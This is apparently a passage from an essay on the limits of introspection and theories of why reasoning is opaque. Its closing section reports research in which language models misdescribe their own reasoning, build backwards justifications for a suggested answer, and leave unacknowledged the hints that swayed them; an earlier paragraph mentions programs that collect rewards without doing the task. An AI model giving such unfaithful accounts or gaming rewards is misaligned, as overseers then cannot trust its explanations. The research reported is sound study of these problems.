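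The organisers discovered the mistake before they analysed any results, and 22 of the laboratories ran a second version with the crossword before the description. This time the effect was 16 points, and it went in the same direction in every laboratory. Verbal overshadowing is therefore one of the best-replicated findings in this area, but its size depends heavily on timing. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) admits that he had approved the faulty procedure without noticing the change, and suggests that the effect's sensitivity to such details may be one reason others had found it hard to replicate.

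Whether describing a face damages memory of it is less clear. A witness might fail to pick the robber because she can no longer recognise him, or because she has become more reluctant to pick anyone. To separate these possibilities, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, tested 1,000 young and 1,000 older adults and gave half of them a line-up without the culprit. In both age groups, people who had described the culprit made fewer correct identifications but were no worse at telling guilty from innocent faces. They had become more cautious, which may be an advantage when the police have arrested the wrong man. An earlier study by Wilson and others, with much the same method, did find that people got worse at telling the faces apart. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, published in May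 2026, notes that describing a person sometimes makes them easier to recognise.

Verbal overshadowing bears on premise 4 only indirectly, because a witness who describes a robber isn't describing her own reasoning. In a more closely related 1993 study, Schooler and two colleagues reported that people who talked through their thoughts solved fewer puzzles that require a sudden insight, but did no worse on puzzles they could solve step by step. Schooler now says, however, that he got effects more easily at first than he did later, both in this research and in several other projects.

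The best-known evidence that examining one's reasons can spoil a choice comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In one study, 49 students tasted strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of about 0.55. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less, with an average correlation of about 0.11. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and those who analysed their reasons also made choices further from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons can lead people to focus on poor criteria and base their choices on them.

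But students who disagree with an expert about jam haven't necessarily made a mistake. In a follow-up paper, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about their reasons might even make people's preferences better informed, so they measured satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons beforehand were less happy with their posters a few weeks later. This is a better test because only the students could say whether they still liked their posters.

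No large preregistered replication of the jam experiment seems to exist. A similar claim is that people choose better between complicated options when they are distracted than when they think carefully. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues tested this in a large study of 399 participants, found no such advantage, and concluded from a meta-analysis that the earlier evidence was unreliable. The jam result may be more reliable than that evidence, but a study of 49 students is still weak support.

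### When explaining helps

Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would not change how people reason, but that having to explain themselves might. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.03 between speaking and performance. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who stayed silent. But every kind of report tended to slow people down.

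This is fairly direct evidence for premise 3 and against premise 4, at least for the kinds of tasks in those studies. Speaking slowed people down, but they didn't make more mistakes. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though the analysis covers far more people than any of the experiments on golfers or jam.

In a 1962 experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith, schoolboys moved discs between pegs to rebuild a tower, following strict rules. Some had to give a reason for every move, and they later solved a harder version in fewer moves than boys who had worked silently. Having to give a reason probably stopped them from making moves at random, and so changed how they reasoned. An explanation that improves someone's thinking is useful, but it doesn't show how they would have thought without having to explain.

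Education researchers have found similar benefits. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons and found that students who had to explain material to themselves learned more than those who didn't, by about half a standard deviation. A 2017 meta-analysis of mathematics learning by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and others found smaller benefits, with less evidence that they last. In most of these studies, students explained why a step in a proof or a fact about the heart made sense, not how they had reached an answer. The studies show that stopping to explain needn't break a learner's train of thought, but they don't really test self-monitoring.

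Research on accountability is more relevant, because it concerns people who expect to defend how they reached a judgement. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinions they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about how they decided than what they decided.

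But in 2011 Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported that people who had to justify how they reached a judgement did better than people held accountable for the outcome only when the right answer was a simple sum of separate clues. Having to justify the process gave no advantage when the clues interacted and people did better by comparing a case with others they remembered. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and others described a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, though both groups did better than forecasters held accountable for neither. So having to explain one's reasoning may help less than being held accountable for accuracy, but it doesn't seem to make reasoning worse.

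### What decides between harm and help

Practice explains a lot of the difference. Attention made experienced players worse with their right foot and better with their left, and explanation helps mostly with tasks that people haven't mastered. A person with a new problem is already working step by step, so she has no smooth routine to disrupt.

It also matters whether the material is already in words. A boy moving discs can easily say that he needs to free the largest one, but a witness will struggle to say what makes one face different from seven others, and the taste of jam is at least as hard to describe. People who have to explain such things tend to mention whatever is easiest to say and may then give it too much weight. If the renter had listed her reasons before choosing a flat, she would certainly have included the commute but might have left out the gloomy hallway. She could then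 have chosen a well-located flat that she would dislike every evening.

The effect of watching one's own thinking also depends on when it happens. Typists and golfers did worse when they monitored a movement while making it, and students analysed their reasons before they rated the jams. Reviewing a putt after the ball has stopped can still affect the next one. In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson found that skilled golfers who spent five minutes describing their putting needed more attempts afterwards than those who had done something unrelated, while less skilled golfers were not harmed. In verbal overshadowing, too, witnesses describe the face after seeing it but before they have to recognise it. A review is safest when the person won't soon need the same skill or memory again.

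These factors usually occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. Keystrokes are practised, hard to describe and fast, whereas the steps of an unfamiliar puzzle are new, easy to describe and slow. Most reasoning that people want to explain to each other is more like the puzzle, but a doctor's instant diagnosis or a chess master's first impression of a position may be more like typing.

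### From a little monitoring to full tracking

All these experiments compare ordinary people with other ordinary people who monitor or explain what they are doing slightly more than usual. The golfers tracked one moment in a swing, and the typists tracked which hand they were using. Nobody has tested a person who tracks even half of her reasoning, because no such person exists.

The experiments measure what happens when someone diverts attention to a skill that normally runs without it. People have only one narrow channel of attention, and the golfers had to use it for a job they had never practised. Their shots finished several centimetres further from the target when they watched one detail of the swing, but that doesn't show that tracking every detail would be far worse in a brain that had separate circuits for keeping the record, or that had used such a record since birth. The typists'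 automatic response to their own errors suggests that separate monitoring can work well, and results from Beilock and Carr's filmed golfers suggest that people can adapt to self-consciousness within one course of training.

Premise 4 is therefore untested as a claim about full tracking, and results from small increases in tracking can't safely be extended that far. A narrower version has reasonable support. People often do worse when they attend to the steps of a well-practised skill while using it, and they sometimes judge worse after describing something hard to put into words. For slow reasoning that is already in words, the evidence mostly favours the opposite conclusion, because people who explain themselves take longer but usually do at least as well.

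The narrower version also gives the evolutionary argument weaker support than it seems to. Natural selection would have acted on differences between people who grew up with slightly more or slightly less access to their own reasoning, not between adults who suddenly had to watch their hands and adults who didn't. No experiment has compared people with such lifelong differences in access. Even if extra access did make some skills unreliable, brains could have avoided much of the harm by shielding those skills from attention while leaving slower reasoning open to inspection.

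## Why did evolution leave reasoning partly opaque?

Premise 5, that natural selection favoured partial access, needs a more specific explanation than the general drawbacks of tracking mental processes. The human brain has too little storage and energy to record every nerve signal, and monitoring a task can disrupt it, as when people type worse while watching their hands. But these drawbacks don't explain why someone can be wrong about what made her like a job applicant. She could record the main influence in only a few bits, after she had made the judgement.

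Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for why evolution left reasoning partly opaque. Most were trying to explain something else, such as consciousness, lying or argument, and their theories explain opacity almost incidentally. Several of the explanations could be true of different parts of the mind. They differ most on whether people ever benefited from not knowing how they reason.

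### A self-model only has to be good enough

To reach for a cup, the brain needs to know roughly where the arm is and how it will move, but it doesn't need a list of muscle fibres. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain controls attention in a similar way. By attention he means processing some signals more deeply at the expense of others. According to his attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of this process, which represents what a person is attending to but leaves out the competition between neurons that produces attention. When people describe their own awareness, they are describing this model, so they can't mention what it omits.

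In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a model helps to control attention. They trained a small artificial neural network to catch a falling ball in a game. Visual noise covered the scene except inside a small window, which stood in for attention and which the network could move. One version of the network also received a map of where its window was, and it learned to follow the ball and catch it. When they disabled the map after training, this network played much worse. A network that never had the map learned poorly, although in principle it received enough information to learn the game.

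This is evidence that a controller benefits from having some model of itself. But the map accurately recorded the window's position, and the researchers didn't compare it with a more detailed self-model. We therefore don't know how a network that could also inspect its own activations would have performed in comparison.

Whether a simple model is enough also depends on the question. In *The Self*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) argues that people need several models of themselves. A driver whose car won't start thinks about mechanical parts if the key is stuck, circuits if there is no spark, and fuel if the tank may be empty. Each of a person's self-models is likewise useful for some questions and misleading for others, and a single model that covered everything would soon be too complex to use. The renter may think of herself as practical. That model helps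 her plan a budget, but it could lead her to overlook the gloomy hallway when she explains her choice of flat.

In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people don't notice that their picture of themselves is a model because they have no access to the earlier stages of processing that built it. He calls such a model transparent, even though its workings are hidden, because people look through it without noticing it. He later suggested that our ancestors needed to know that there was a bear, but that also representing the fact that their brains were representing one would have used scarce resources for little benefit.

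Some of the best evidence for this view comes from illusions about the body. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's hand behind a screen, then brushed it and a visible rubber hand at the same time. People commonly came to feel the touch on the rubber hand and said that it seemed to be their own, though they knew it was rubber. Reasoning is a less obvious case, because someone doing mental arithmetic knows that she is thinking and may suspect that she has made a mistake, whereas people seldom wonder whether their hands are theirs.

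### Parts that know little about one another

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave the classic argument for building complex systems from separate parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who made watches of 1,000 pieces each. Whenever a customer phoned, the watchmaker had to put down his work, and any unfinished assembly fell apart. Tempus built each watch in one go, while Hora built stable units of ten pieces, joined ten of those into a larger unit, and joined ten larger units into a watch.

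Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece. Tempus must add 1,000 pieces in a row without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora must add only ten in a row, which he will manage about 90% of the time, though he has to do it 111 times for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports his point just as well.

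Simon thought the same arithmetic applies to evolution, so complex organisms tend to be what he called nearly decomposable. The components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact weakly with each other, and in the long run each part responds only to the overall output of the others. A mutation can then change one part, or one part can fail, without disrupting the rest. In a mind built this way, the parts that produce speech would receive conclusions from other parts without the steps behind them. Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines exploitation as one part of the mind using another without understanding how it works, and he considers this the most common relationship between parts.

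The philosopher Jerry Fodor described such parts in more detail in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are fast, automatic systems for tasks such as seeing and understanding speech. They are encapsulated, so they can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Encapsulation makes a module fast because the module doesn't have to search everything a person believes before producing an answer.

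But encapsulation only limits the information a module can use. Fodor listed opacity, or limited access to a module's intermediate results, as a separate property, and a system could have one without the other. Similarly, a judge can forbid a jury to read the newspapers while a camera records its discussions. Fodor also thought that modules don't weigh evidence or form beliefs, because almost any fact might be relevant to those tasks. His theory could therefore explain why people can't say how they recognise a face, but not why they struggle to say how they chose a flat.

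Some evolutionary psychologists went further and proposed that the whole mind consists of modules. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the decades of dispute over this idea rest on a misunderstanding. Fodor's modules are whatever lies outside the control of a central self, while evolutionary psychologists mean only that different parts of the mind have different functions. Both descriptions can be useful, but they apply at different levels, just as vanilla can be described by its taste or by the structure of the vanillin molecule. In their view, there is no separate "you" at the level of mechanisms that could have or lack access to the other mechanisms.

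If they are right, the question becomes why the mechanisms that produce explanations receive so little information from the mechanisms that make choices. Specialisation alone doesn't explain this, since an accountant and a lawyer do different jobs but can still share their files.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson offered a possible answer in 2013. They simulated the evolution of small neural networks that received eight pixels as input and had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves. Some runs selected networks for performance alone, while others also favoured networks with fewer connections. After 25,000 generations, the networks also selected for fewer connections were much more modular and often handled the two halves separately. They also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task.

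This is good evidence that modules can arise without direct selection for modularity. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy in real brains, so it's reasonable to assume that connections carry a penalty. But the simulated networks couldn't report on themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which connections a brain would do without. Selection would have kept a link from the systems that make choices to the systems that explain them if it was useful enough.

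Some links of this kind should be useful, because a mind that learns from success has to work out which of its steps deserve the credit. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) compares this with a firm whose salesman, Charles, wins a large order for radios that it can't deliver. If employees answer only to their supervisors, Charles earns praise for doing as he was told. If the firm rewards only what helped the whole business, someone has to trace how his sale contributed to the result. Minsky thinks minds need both policies. The first is easier to arrange and teaches more things at once, but it can teach bad habits.

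He had learned this from the Snarc, a forty-part machine he built that strengthened connections after each success. It quickly learned to solve easy mazes but never solved hard problems. A part that had helped at one turn and hurt at another received credit for both. Brains solve much harder problems, so they presumably do some tracing. Explaining opacity by insulation still leaves open why so little of that tracing reaches speech.

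### A mind that could reach its own reward

Minsky makes a bolder claim in a section of the same book called "Self-Knowledge Is Dangerous". Pleasure normally follows success and encourages people to repeat what worked. If a person could control that system, he argues, she could feel the pleasure of success without succeeding, and she would stop achieving anything. Natural selection would soon eliminate such minds, so the ones that remain should be unable to tamper with their own rewards.

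Animals behave roughly this way when researchers give them the chance. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session when they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some rats chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

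But those rats knew nothing about their brains and needed only a wire and a lever. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* describes a similar problem in programs that learn from rewards, which sometimes find ways to collect the full reward without doing the task. The article compares them to drug addicts, who get pleasure without the effort that would normally earn it. Neither addicts nor programs need to understand their own reward systems to do this.

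Minsky's argument is about control, and access to information doesn't always bring control. A doctor who can explain exactly how opioids produce pleasure can't produce that pleasure by thinking about the explanation. Natural selection could therefore have made the reward system safe by preventing people from changing it at will, while still letting them observe it.

A weaker version of the argument may still be right, because people can reward themselves a little by imagining things. Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen reported in 2011 that people who had fantasised about an ideal future had less energy for pursuing it. If daydreams can reduce effort even slightly, more direct control over reward could reduce it further. But this would explain only why selection protected the reward system, not why it hid how the renter compared two flats.

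### Motives hidden from other people

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. If animals gain by deceiving each other, selection should favour those that can spot a deceiver. It should then also favour deceivers who don't know they are deceiving, because they have nothing to give away. William von Hippel and Trivers developed this idea in a 2011 paper. A liar has to keep her story straight while hiding the truth and controlling her nerves, but someone who believes what she says doesn't have to do any of this. Others are also likely to blame her less if they discover that what she said was false.

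Suppose the renter really took the second flat to impress her colleagues, but says she took it for the commute. She will probably sound more convincing if she believes this herself. Trivers's theory therefore gives a reason why motives would be hidden from the people who have them, even if becoming aware of them took no effort.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this theory in two experiments with a total of 688 participants, published in 2019. Everyone first did a difficult mental task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before the conversations, those participants privately rated their own performance more highly than the rest did. The researchers also used partly random feedback to raise some participants' confidence, which made them more persuasive. With Egon Tripodi,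 they later found a similar effect at international debating competitions, where debaters' views moved towards the side they had been randomly assigned.

These are unusually direct tests for an evolutionary theory. They show that an opportunity to persuade can change what people privately believe, and that holding such a belief can help them persuade others. But the beliefs were about how well they had done or which side was right. The experiments didn't measure whether people knew less about how they had reached those beliefs, and the theory would need that to be true to explain opaque reasoning.

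Another objection is that people may not be good enough at spotting lies to make self-deception worthwhile. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people could tell lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these studies used strangers who had little at stake and couldn't ask questions, whereas people in small communities knew each other well and could compare stories. That is a fair reply, but it also means we can learn little from the best evidence on lie detection about the conditions in which self-deception would have evolved.

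### Reasons for an audience

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also start from conversation. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people mainly produce reasons to justify themselves and to persuade others. Most judgements come from intuitions whose workings people can't see. When someone asks for a reason, they look for one that the listener will accept. The reason can be useful without describing what caused the judgement, because it tells the listener what to expect from the speaker. If the renter says she chose because of the commute, her friend can hold her to that reason the next time she moves.

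This view predicts that people will be more lenient with their own reasons than with other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the researchers who discovered choice blindness asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. Later they showed participants arguments supposedly made by other people, one of which was the participant's own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. So people could often see flaws they had missed in their own argument once they thought it was someone else's.

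This supports the claim that people produce reasons without checking them carefully. It is weaker evidence about evolution, since people might be lenient with arguments they have just thought of simply because those arguments feel familiar. It also concerns how good the arguments were, not whether they were faithful.

Frith similarly proposes that the ability to report on one's own mind evolved because it helps people make decisions together, and that it is useful even though it gives little access to the underlying processes. In a 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami, Frith and others, pairs of people tried to spot a faint visual signal. When they disagreed, they talked it over and chose a joint answer. If their eyesight was about equally good, the pair did better than either member alone, even when no one told them which answers were right. They could do this by comparing how sure they were,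 without knowing how their brains had processed the signal.

Frith also discusses a study in which players could pay to punish others who had contributed too little to a shared pot. Players punished those who had chosen to give little but not those who had been instructed to, though the loss was the same. Groups can therefore use reports of whether an act was deliberate, as well as reports of confidence. If reporting evolved for such uses, people should be relatively good at reporting what their partners need to know and poor at reporting the rest. This fits well with Reyes and Sackur's observation that people can report their confidence but not the processes behind it.

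The social accounts explain why people report their reasons and why a false reason can be useful, but not why an accurate report wouldn't have been more useful. For example, a partner who knew that the renter had judged a flat by its dark hallway could have told her to turn on the light.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people have no special access to their own judgements and decisions. They infer them from their own behaviour, feelings and inner speech, using the same ability with which they interpret other people. In his account, that ability evolved because understanding and predicting others was useful. Self-knowledge came as a by-product, so its accuracy is limited by the available evidence.

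Carruthers points to cases in which people misread themselves much as they might misread a stranger. In a 2003 study by Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty, people nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message through headphones, supposedly to test the equipment. Those who nodded became more confident in whatever they were thinking, so strong arguments persuaded them more, while weak ones persuaded them less because they trusted their own objections more. They seem to have taken their nodding as evidence that they agreed with their own thoughts.

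According to *Introspection, What?*, many philosophers hold the opposite view, that the mind has one or more fairly simple mechanisms for monitoring itself. The homes experiment partly supports this view, because participants described their own weights better than observers could. Carruthers can reply that participants had more to interpret, because they heard their own inner speech and the observers didn't. A clearer test would be to find people who are bad at reading other people's minds but normal at reading their own. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that some autistic people fit this description. Carruthers disagrees, and later studies of autism have produced mixed results.

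### Invented reasons that turn out useful

The Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that when someone can't find the real reason for her action, making one up can improve her later decisions. People often act from habit, instinct or social custom, which don't contain reasons in the usual sense but may reflect useful experience. When a person asks which beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, she turns some of that experience into a form she can reason with.

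For instance, the renter may dislike dim hallways because she tripped in one as a child, an accident she has forgotten. If she concludes that she must care about safety, she has invented a reason, because no thought about safety influenced her choice. But she may now check the stairs and locks in the next flat she views, which her dislike of dim hallways would not have made her do. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions.

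People do adopt reasons and preferences they never had. In 2014 Johansson, Hall and their colleagues reported that people who had been tricked into defending a face they had rejected were more likely to choose that face later. This result supports Cushman's claim that people use their own apparent behaviour as evidence of what they want. It also illustrates the main weakness of his theory, because the preference came from the experimenter's sleight of hand. There was no useful experience to recover, and the participants learned something false about their tastes.

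Inventing reasons for actions we can't explain helps only if those actions are wise often enough to outweigh the times they are mistaken. Cushman gives reasons to expect this, since habits and instincts would not have lasted if they usually led to bad decisions. But to test whether invented reasons help, researchers would need to compare the later decisions of people who had rationalised with those of people who hadn't, in situations where some answers were better than others.

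Cushman's theory also changes what needs explaining, because if a habit contains no reasons, the renter isn't missing a reason that exists somewhere in her brain. More access to it might show her that a dim hallway triggers an unpleasant feeling, but she would need to know about the accident to learn why that feeling was worth having. The theory explains why people who lacked real reasons might have evolved to invent some, without requiring that they benefited from the lack.

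### Reporting came late

Alternatively, natural selection may never have favoured opacity. Animals could see, remember and choose for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk about it. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Timothy Wilson argues that people have no access to many mental processes because these evolved before consciousness did. Language and conscious reasoning then developed on top of systems that already worked, and connections from the older parts to the newer ones may never have arisen.

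If this is right, premise 5 is false, and people would lack access for the same reason they lack wheels. Biologists have often warned against assuming that every trait exists because it was useful. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave the best-known version of this warning in 1979, using the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. These tapering spaces between the arches hold fine mosaics, but they exist because setting a dome on rounded arches leaves gaps.

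Minsky points out that people don't know thinking happens in the brain until someone tells them, which fits this explanation well. Aristotle believed that people thought with their hearts and that the brain cooled the blood. It is hard to imagine how such ignorance could have helped anyone, and human evolution may simply never have supplied the information.

In 1992, the psychologist Arthur Reber argued that unconscious learning evolved long before conscious reasoning, and that older abilities should be more robust and vary less from person to person. A year earlier, he and two colleagues had found that people's scores on a conscious reasoning task were strongly related to their IQ, while their success at unconsciously learning the rules of an artificial language was only weakly related to it. These results fit his argument, but poorly designed tests can also produce weak correlations, and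 small differences between people don't reveal when an ability evolved.

Practised skills are a more serious problem for this explanation. Typing and changing gear are recent inventions, and people learn them with full attention. Yet skilled typists and drivers can no longer describe what their fingers and feet do. Defenders can say that practice shifts a new skill to old circuits. If so, the age of a skill predicts whether it will be opaque only if researchers also know which circuits it uses.

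The late arrival of reporting also can't explain why useful connections didn't develop afterwards. People have probably been talking for at least a hundred thousand years, and they can report some of what they think. Where a connection is still missing, either the right mutations never occurred or the connection wasn't useful enough to spread.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be compared by asking which processes each would leave opaque.

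| Explanation | What should be opaque | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A simple self-model is enough | Details that don't help people control themselves | A network played better with a simple self-model than with none. No one tried a detailed one. |
| Insulated parts | The steps inside each specialised part | Charging for connections produced modules in simulations, but the networks couldn't report on themselves. |
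| Protecting the reward system | The machinery of pleasure and motivation | Rats will starve for direct reward. No test shows that self-knowledge adds to the danger. |
| Persuading others | Embarrassing motives more than harmless ones | Hoping to persuade people raises confidence, and confidence persuades. Knowledge of one's reasoning is untested. |
| Reasons for an audience | Whatever listeners don't ask about or can't use | People are lenient with their own arguments, and pairs gain from comparing confidence. |
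| Useful inventions | Habits and instincts | People adopt preferences after defending them. Whether this improves later choices is largely untested. |
| Reporting came late | Processes that evolved early | Unconscious learning depends less on IQ, but practised modern skills are opaque too. |

Earlier experiments can rule out some of these as complete explanations. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings had no obvious motive to hide it from themselves, since nobody would think less of them for preferring the right-hand pair. Self-deception therefore can't be the main reason they were unaware of it. The danger of tampering with rewards also doesn't explain why people in the homes experiment misdescribed how they combined their weights.

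Those participants knew the weight they had given each attribute much better than they knew their method. This is roughly what we would expect if people learn to report what others ask about, since a friend is more likely to ask whether the kitchen mattered than whether the renter added up all the features or went by one. But it also fits the idea of a simple self-model, because a person who regrets a choice can decide to give the kitchen more weight next time without knowing her method. Several explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't use the experiment to decide between them.

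A better test would compare hidden influences that would embarrass people with ones that wouldn't. Researchers could ask people to judge job applications, using the applicant's race to influence some judgements and the order of the files to influence others, with effects of equal size. If ignorance of our own reasoning evolved to help us persuade others, people should be worse at reporting the influence of race. If it comes from missing connections, both influences should be about equally hard to report. The researchers would need to pay participants for accurate answers, since people may know about a prejudice and deny it.

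### Not worth having, or better not to have?

The explanations make two quite different claims about access. One is that it wasn't worth its cost. The other is that opacity was itself an advantage. Suppose that access to some part of a person's reasoning adds *b* to her reproductive success. It takes away *c* because the tissue and energy have other uses, and *h* because the knowledge itself does harm. Selection favours access only if

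*b* > *c* + *h*

Knowledge of one's own reasoning may have been harmless if people lacked it only because its benefit, *b*, was smaller than the resources it required, *c*. If opacity was an advantage, the harm from that knowledge, *h*, was larger than *b*, so selection would have kept people ignorant even if access had required no resources.

Graziano and Metzinger mostly make the weaker claim, as does anyone who argues from the resources that connections need. Minsky, in his argument about reward, and Trivers, in his argument about deception, make the stronger one. Mercier and Sperber, Frith, and Cushman are in between. They think giving reasons is an advantage, but people could benefit from giving reasons without also benefiting from their ignorance. Wilson's explanation requires neither claim, because selection can't act on access that never arose.

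The stronger claim, that evolution favored opacity, needs more evidence because organisms lack almost every ability they could conceivably have. People can't sense the heat of their prey as pit vipers can, and nobody concludes that sensing it would have hurt them. The lack of an ability is usually a poor candidate for an adaptation. The biologist George Williams wrote in 1966 that adaptation is an onerous concept, to be used only when it is really necessary.

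Some cave fish have no eyes, though their ancestors could see, so biologists can reasonably ask whether eyes used too much energy in the dark or did some harm there. A similar question would make sense for human reasoning if our ancestors had once had fuller access to it and then lost it, but there is no sign that they did.

To show that opacity was an advantage, researchers would have to find that knowing one's own reasoning does harm, that the harm outweighs the benefits, and that opacity is concentrated where the harm would be greatest. Research on self-deception has begun to address the first point by showing that confidence makes people more persuasive. It hasn't shown that people are especially ignorant of motives they would want to hide.

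The stronger claim would be most plausible for information that is missing even though it takes few resources to provide, such as the rule for combining weights, which can be named in less than 3 bits. If *c* is tiny, it can't explain much. But *b* may be tiny too, because ancestral humans had little use for knowing which rule they followed, and nothing about the rule seems harmful to know. Morris's proposal that people could notice more of their reasoning if they attended to it also weakens the claim, because selection should have made ignorance harder to remove if it had protected people from serious harm.

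Both claims also assume that people inherit differences in how well they know their own reasoning. Accuracy varied widely in the homes experiment. Giving the same test to identical and fraternal twins would show whether any of that variation is inherited today, but not whether such variation was inherited when human reasoning evolved.

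## Do language models know how they reach their answers?

Researchers can save every number computed by a language model, the kind of artificial neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare that record with the model's description of its own reasoning. Nobody can record every signal in a person's brain to make the same comparison. Researchers can also ask the same model the same question twice with one detail changed, whereas a shopper can see four pairs of stockings for the first time only once. If language models misdescribe their own reasoning much as people do, that might seem to support premise 6, that the designers of artificial minds face the same limits.

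### An explanation is more output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed series of layers, each of which recalculates them. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can't work longer on a hard question before producing a token, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). But it can write down intermediate steps and build on them as it produces later tokens. These written steps are called the chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before answering.

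A language model explains how it reached an answer in the same way it produced the answer, one token at a time. No separate part of the system looks up what happened and reports it. The numbers the model computed for earlier tokens usually remain available to it, so an accurate report is possible in principle. But training mostly rewards models for writing what a person might have written, or what a human or automatic grader approves of, and an explanation can meet either standard without matching the computation that produced the answer.

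A chain of thought serves as the model's scratch paper as well as an explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat it as stored working state rather than as a message to a reader. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Similarly, someone who multiplies large numbers on paper leaves a fairly reliable trace because she needs her notes to get the right answer, but if she already knows the answer, her working could be just for show.

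### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked one of its smaller models to add 36 and 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

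The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and a person doing mental arithmetic may truthfully report using it. But nothing in the circuit the researchers traced seems to correspond to carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. If so, its explanation came from general knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson thought their subjects' explanations did. Anyone who had never looked inside the model would have guessed the same method, so the explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge.

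The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions, and some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. The model might therefore do something closer to carrying that the researchers missed. But they tested part of their account by changing the model's computation. When the model was about to complete a date as 1995 using the same last-digit fact, they replaced that fact with the one for 9 plus 9, and the date became 1998.

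The same model's written reasoning was faithful on another problem. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its activations. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it described a calculation that they found no trace of. When they suggested a final answer, it worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would produce that answer, then presented this as an ordinary calculation. The written steps looked equally plausible in all these cases, so a reader could not have told which ones to believe.

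### Hints that change the answer

Most tests of faithfulness examine only what the model writes. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's group comparisons, this method shows which individual answers the hint probably changed, though a model might occasionally switch for some other reason.

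In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with model size.

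These higher figures don't show that models became more faithful in a year. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

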